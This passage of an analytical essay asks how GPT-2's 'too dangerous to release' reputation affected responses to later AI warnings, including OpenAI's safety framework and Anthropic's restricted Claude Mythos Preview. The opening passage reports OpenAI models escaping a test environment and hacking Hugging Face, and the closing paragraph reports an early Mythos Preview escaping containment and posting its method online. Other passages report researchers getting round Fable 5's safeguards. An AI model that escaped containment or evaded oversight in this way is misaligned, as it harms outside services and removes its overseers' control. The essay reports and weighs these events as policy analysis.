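OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports his point about large steps. Its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with four other services. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody had been running the relevant monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had years of experience with earlier models but still did not know what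 to expect from the new one. The incident shows how badly a developer can misjudge its next system, but it does not test what a developer learns from public use, because the model was unreleased.

### Competition as the simpler explanation

Competition can make companies less cautious even if no one persuades them that caution was a mistake. Google's "code red" after the release of ChatGPT is an example. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it might reduce its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the facts, announce the change publicly and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer.

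The critic Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governed OpenAI's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, saw an accelerating race to the bottom. The clause has a sounder basis than they acknowledged, because a rival's release lowers r, the share of the harm that holding back averts. The clause also limits the race, since no developer could undercut the others if all of them followed it. But a single developer that ignored it could lead all the others to reduce their level of protection to just above its own.

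The timing also fits a commercial motive. OpenAI changed the framework right before it released its o3 model, and in the same week it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework. Bogen's suspicion would look much stronger if OpenAI's internal persuasion scores put o3 close to the high level, because the old rules might then have delayed a product.

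Former employees had complained about commercial pressure well before 2025, when OpenAI called its caution over GPT-2 outsized. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, left in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen people familiar with that team told Fortune that it never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. If Leike and these people were right, OpenAI's later description of GPT-2 cannot have started the decline in caution, though it may have helped to excuse it.

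A more recent complaint is harder to assess. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### When developers became stricter

Google DeepMind faced much the same competition as OpenAI and could see the same evidence from the 2024 elections, but in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, it added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a critical threshold. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines the danger as a model that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, probably causing severe harm. If a model reaches the threshold, Google must review the case for its safety before releasing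 it.

In April 2026 Google also added lower thresholds to help it notice less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI had dropped its low and medium levels a year earlier because, it said, they had played no part in its decisions. Neither the quiet elections nor competitive pressure can have forced a developer to stop testing for manipulation. But a threshold is only a promise. A better test of Google's caution would be what it did if a model it wanted to sell reached one.

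OpenAI faced such a test over a different danger, hacking, in August 2026. It concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking, and it paused parts of its training for two weeks. OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Its largest planned training runs remained on hold after the two weeks. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for some training, and staff had to stop a run if they could not dismiss an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

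OpenAI was following a rule from the framework that its critics had called too weak. The rule was to halt further development when a model reached the critical level, until the company had worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted only part of its work, and smaller training runs continued. In 2025 it had expected to revise the framework before any model reached the critical level, but it announced the rewrite only after deciding that Astra might already have reached it.

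OpenAI rated Astra by what the model could do. The company said that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face a month before the pause, and that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack. The timing could still be read as support for Brundage's fear that developers would act only on overwhelming evidence. In September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A company that regarded all early caution as a mistake would probably not have accepted the pause because of test results.

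### Past false alarms in political argument

One of the clearest uses of GPT-2 in an argument about regulation came from Jack Clark, who had helped issue the original warning but later argued against licences for AI developers. He was objecting to licensing, not to all regulation.

The election forecasts have served a similar purpose. In *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay (2025) warn that exaggerated fears could lead governments to pass sweeping laws against AI misinformation that also restrict legitimate speech. They add that attention to AI could distract people from older threats to elections, such as voter intimidation and biased electoral bodies, and from the use of fake nudes to drive women out of public life. Yet they concede that overreacting to AI may prove less harmful in the long run than underreacting, which is a more careful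 conclusion than that experts should be ignored because they were wrong about elections.

Vice President Vance's use of the Gemini pictures in his Paris speech is a less clear example, because the pictures embarrassed Google but were not a failed warning.

Lawmakers still seem to believe warnings. In April 2025, after a quiet election year, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft code of practice had made testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI wrote its 2026 governance document to comply with that code and with a California law on catastrophic risks from AI. These rules may be weaker than they would have been without the false alarms, but regulators still require companies to plan for harms that have not occurred.

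Ordinary people were also still worried. In a study of the 2024 US election that Simon and Altay cite, four out of five respondents expressed some concern about AI's role in election misinformation. The earlier false alarms over GPT-2 and the 2020 election had not made the public dismiss all warnings, though people can be worried without being willing to support a burdensome precaution.

### What tornado warnings can teach

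Weather forecasters have studied the problem of crying wolf for decades, because many of their warnings are false alarms. Over one five-year period, 74% of American tornado warnings were false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Simmons and Sutter, used a statistical model of casualties from 1986 onwards to test whether tornadoes hurt more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. It found strong evidence that they did. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, for *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that a tornado is more likely to kill people in an area where an above-average share of warnings are false alarms.

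Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States about their responses to warnings for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and got a different result. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took protective action. People's beliefs about the ratio were also unrelated to the real figure, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

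Each method has a weakness. Casualty records come from real disasters, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. In surveys, researchers can ask people directly but must rely on what those people report about themselves.

The disagreement matters because it determines whether forecasters should warn less often. American forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing a warning, which reduces false alarms but misses more tornadoes. Suppose that, out of ten tornadoes, forecasters with a low threshold warn of nine and issue 27 false alarms, so 75% of their warnings are false. With a higher threshold they warn of seven and issue seven false alarms, so 50% are false. If fewer false alarms raise the share of people who take shelter from 60% to 80%, the higher threshold protects slightly more people, because 7 × 0.8 is 5.6 and 9 × 0.6 is 5.4. If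 the share stays at 60%, as the survey suggests it might, the higher threshold protects fewer, because 7 × 0.6 is 4.2, compared with 5.4 for the low threshold.

OpenAI faced a similar choice over persuasion. Limiting its framework to the most severe dangers may have made its warnings about weapons and hacking more credible, but also made the company slower to notice manipulation. Whether that tradeoff was worthwhile depends partly on how much false alarms reduce trust, and the evidence from tornado warnings is mixed.

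It is also uncertain how well that evidence applies to AI. Forecasters issue enough tornado warnings to calculate a false-alarm ratio, and it is soon clear whether a tornado came. Warnings about AI are much rarer, concern very different harms and may take years to prove right or wrong. Tornado warnings come from a public weather service, while a company that warns about its own model may also profit from the publicity. Sheltering from a tornado takes a household a few minutes, whereas delaying a model can cost a developer a lot of money.

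The survey's finding about beliefs may apply better to AI. If residents misjudge how often tornado warnings fail, people who know GPT-2 only as the model that was "too dangerous to release" could easily misjudge the record of AI warnings. People outside the labs have to decide whom to trust, whereas developers can look at their own test results. False alarms are therefore more likely to weaken outside pressure on developers than to change what developers believe about a particular model.

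## How did GPT-2's reputation affect the response to Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would offer only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Commentators soon compared the decision with GPT-2. Sceptics used the comparison to explain Anthropic's motives, but it had little visible effect on the people who had to act on the warning. Software companies joined the access programme, security experts argued mostly about the evidence, and in June the US government imposed tighter limits than Anthropic wanted.

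### Who got the model

Under the programme, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them were to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

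Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level of ability soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public. It hoped to release models of the same class later, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output, and planned to test those safeguards on a weaker model first.

Defenders could do more with this delay than with GPT-2's. In 2019 the EFF objected that no company could issue a fix for convincing fake text. But a software company can fix a flaw, and an attacker who later gets an equally capable model can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. A delay could therefore avert a substantial share of the harm (r in the rule for holding back) even if rivals were only months behind, provided defenders worked quickly.

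### What Anthropic published

On the day of the announcement, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. In one test, the model tried to write exploits (programs that turn a flaw into an attack) for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

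In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten up-to-date programs, which Opus 4.6 never managed. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and Carlini and colleagues attributed its ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at assembling complete attacks was a main reason for the restriction.

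Much of the evidence had to stay secret because software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the hidden documents. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its code and confirm that the company had that exact document in April.

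| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Cheaper fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam | Break-ins through flaws in widely used software |
| Evidence of ability | Writing samples and scores on language tests | Working exploits and previously unknown flaws |
| Evidence of what it added for abusers | None measured | 181 exploits, against 2 for the previous model |
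| What outsiders could check | A much smaller version and unselected samples | Flaws already fixed, and later the hidden documents |
| What defenders could do during the delay | Study detection and warn readers | Find and fix flaws |

Anthropic's evidence was much stronger than OpenAI's in 2019, but it still showed ability rather than harm. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not say how likely a serious attack would be if it released the model, and it gave no date for a wider release.

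### "Scare, hype, release"

The investor David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, invoked the boy who cried wolf. A wolf does come in the fable, so the comparison explains why people might ignore a warning without showing that the warning is false. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, traced Anthropic's approach to OpenAI's "early playbook" for GPT-2. It said the caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt", since Anthropic had little to lose by creating a buzz while its model was ahead of its rivals.

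Marcus made the harshest version of this criticism in June, after Anthropic had released a model of the same class. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had all worked on OpenAI's 2019 announcement before moving to Anthropic. He accused them of "running literally the same play for seven years", which he summed up as "Scare, hype, release." He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the April warning.

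Some of the same people were involved in both decisions, but that fits the norm-setting rationale just as well. If GPT-2 was a rehearsal, some of those who took part could be expected to hold back a more dangerous model later. Marcus's history therefore can't show whether the 2026 warning was sincere or correct. The Decoder gave much the same history, including Clark's role, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion because, it said, there was "real evidence on the table" this time.

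Some critics also relied on the press's version of the GPT-2 story when they compared Anthropic with OpenAI. Marcus called OpenAI's 2019 announcement the "too dangerous to release" post, but that phrase came from headlines and appears in neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing. Because OpenAI hedged its announcement, it is a much weaker example of a false alarm than the version people remember.

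### How security experts judged it

The software developer Simon Willison acknowledged that such a warning has publicity value but accepted this one. In Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, he wrote that "in this case I expect their caution is warranted". He had checked one of Anthropic's claims, about a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, by finding the recent fix in the project's public records and confirming the age of the surrounding code.

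Willison also quoted maintainers of important open-source software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written reports of flaws had changed within about a month from obvious rubbish to real findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. They were describing AI tools in general, so their experience supports Anthropic's account of the trend but does not show that Mythos Preview needed restricting.

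The security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie were more critical. They took the decision to hold the model back as evidence of seriousness, but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" (Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*). Anthropic had not reported how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. If a model produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them, which would make it less useful to an unskilled attacker. Schneier and Lie also said that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models.

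Schneier and Lie also objected that Anthropic was choosing which infrastructure to defend first, and that the people who depended on the rest had no say. They wanted access for outside specialists, such as experts on medical devices and industrial controls, because 50 companies could not replace the expertise of a whole research community. These are criticisms of how Anthropic restricted the model, and they would still apply if the model were as dangerous as Anthropic said.

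By the time Anthropic reported its first results, Schneier had become more hostile. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic accepted that public models could find large numbers of flaws and was mainly concerned about the ability to exploit them. Aisle's result is also limited, because a flaw is easier to find again once someone has announced that it exists.

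Neither Willison nor Schneier and Lie mentioned GPT-2 in these pieces. They disagreed about what Anthropic had shown and what it should disclose, which suggests that specialists were judging the new warning mainly on its merits. But one reader who commented under Schneier's essay accepted that Mythos was an advance and still dismissed the warning as "pure marketing hype", like OpenAI's "nearly identical claim" about GPT-2. Comments like this show that GPT-2 still had this reputation among people who follow technology, but they don't show how many of them would have believed Anthropic without it.

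### A public version after nine weeks

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which only approved organisations could use. According to Anthropic, separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

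With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's hacking tests, but these did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made some progress towards one in a short trial.

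Marcus took the release as proof of hype, saying that a model supposedly too dangerous in April was suddenly safe because Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on". Anthropic said it had been improving its safeguards since then. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, attributed the timing to growing confidence in them, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026).

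Marcus overlooks what Anthropic left out of the public model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it "will be blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks". OpenAI ended its delay in 2019 by publishing the same model it had withheld, whereas Anthropic released most of its model's abilities and tried to withhold the one it had warned about.

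The timing does give Marcus some support. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), on 2 June, that it had yet to develop the highly robust safeguards a general release would need. A week later it declared its safeguards robust enough. Nolan noted that the release also came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

The two statements can be partly reconciled. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and those on Fable 5 were strong but imprecise. Anthropic admitted they would block some harmless requests and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. Commercial pressure may therefore have affected the date, even if the safeguards worked. Internal test results from May and early June would show whether the safeguards improved in time or Anthropic relaxed its standard.

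### When the government wanted more caution

Three days after the release, US officials ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

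The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Project Glasswing partner, could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify some software flaws. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including some from rivals, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it named could also reproduce the exploit. If so, this bypass added almost no risk.

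In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic protested that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) read this as an attempt to avoid further delays.

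Officials shut down a leading company's best model over one reported bypass, which they would hardly have done if GPT-2 had taught them to dismiss such warnings. Their reaction may itself have been a false alarm. Anthropic's warnings in April probably made them more alert to a bypass in June, when the company was trying to persuade them that its safeguards had reduced the danger. The order also cost Anthropic more than two weeks of sales, which made the April warnings look less like good marketing, although the company could not have foreseen the order in April.

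### What the two readings predict

If the April warning was mainly hype, outside testers should have found little special about the model, and Anthropic should have dropped the restriction once it had generated publicity. If the delay was meant for building defences, partners should have used it to fix many serious flaws, and the public version should have lacked the dangerous ability for as long as the danger lasted.

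Few attacks with Mythos Preview itself were likely under either reading, because so few people could use it. Marcus's remark that the world had not ended two months later therefore does not support one reading over the other.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

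Anthropic also answered part of Schneier and Lie's complaint. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. In April, Anthropic had reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two measures are not identical, but the larger sample is less favorable to the model, as one would expect if the April cases had been chosen partly for their good results.

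The record on fixing flaws is much weaker. Open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. Across all severities, they had fixed 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also put the share at roughly 6%. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

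Anthropic replied that many of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes in its count. It put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably leaves out flaws nobody had fixed yet, so the true average must be longer. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Those using a public Anthropic model had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

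These figures run only to 22 May, but they suggest that nine weeks was too short for the defenders who most needed help. If Anthropic had released the model on 9 June without safeguards, attackers could probably have used many flaws it had already reported. The protection people got from the delay therefore depended heavily on the classifiers and less on the repairs.

The AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview in April and called it "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when cyber abilities were already improving rapidly (OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). It was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. These results are evidence against the idea that Anthropic had made up the advance. But the smaller of the two simulated networks was weakly defended, so success there did not show that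 the model could break into a well-protected company.

By December, newer models could do much more. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken over a hardened company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

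The December results cannot show how dangerous Mythos Preview was in April, but they support Anthropic's forecast that the ability would spread. On 2 June the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to 12 months. About six months later, one rival had gone well beyond that class. A developer that had waited for maintainers to fix everything would have seen the ability spread before they finished.

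**Misuse.** When the government intervened in June, Anthropic said that nobody had told it of a jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm. The model had been in public use for only three days, and the company had an obvious interest in reporting no harm. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models in July was the clearest sign that such abilities can do real damage. No criminal was involved, so the incident doesn't show how many people would misuse a capable model.

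Anthropic never simply dropped the restriction. In October it set up three levels of access for security professionals who could show their work was legitimate. Fable 5.2, a later public version, still passes many questions about hacking to weaker models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The June dispute gave Anthropic a political reason to keep these limits, but the company had already built them.

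Overall, this evidence counts strongly against the claim that the danger was invented, but much less against the claim that Anthropic benefited from publicising it, since a true warning can also be good marketing. Marcus's strongest argument is that Anthropic had a commercial incentive to sound alarming. To show that the incentive was decisive, he would need evidence that the company exaggerated what it knew, such as internal tests with less impressive results.

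### Doubts inside the companies

In November the debate turned to unreleased models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than both companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

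Marcus could call this more of the same, since rumours of an astonishing secret model bring publicity. But a company earns nothing directly from a product it can't sell, and staff who want training to stop are asking for something that would hurt their employers. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Whether they do so will be better evidence of their sincerity than these statements.

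GPT-2 has little bearing on this debate. The fears that Axios reported arose from tests of current models, which people can judge without an opinion about GPT-2's release in 2019. GPT-2 is also a misleading comparison. People debating its release assumed that it could do no harm while OpenAI kept it, since it only produced text on request.

The assumption that an unreleased model is safe no longer holds. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's safety report, recounted that an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a secured test environment during internal use, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. The OpenAI model that helped to attack Hugging Face was also unreleased. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.
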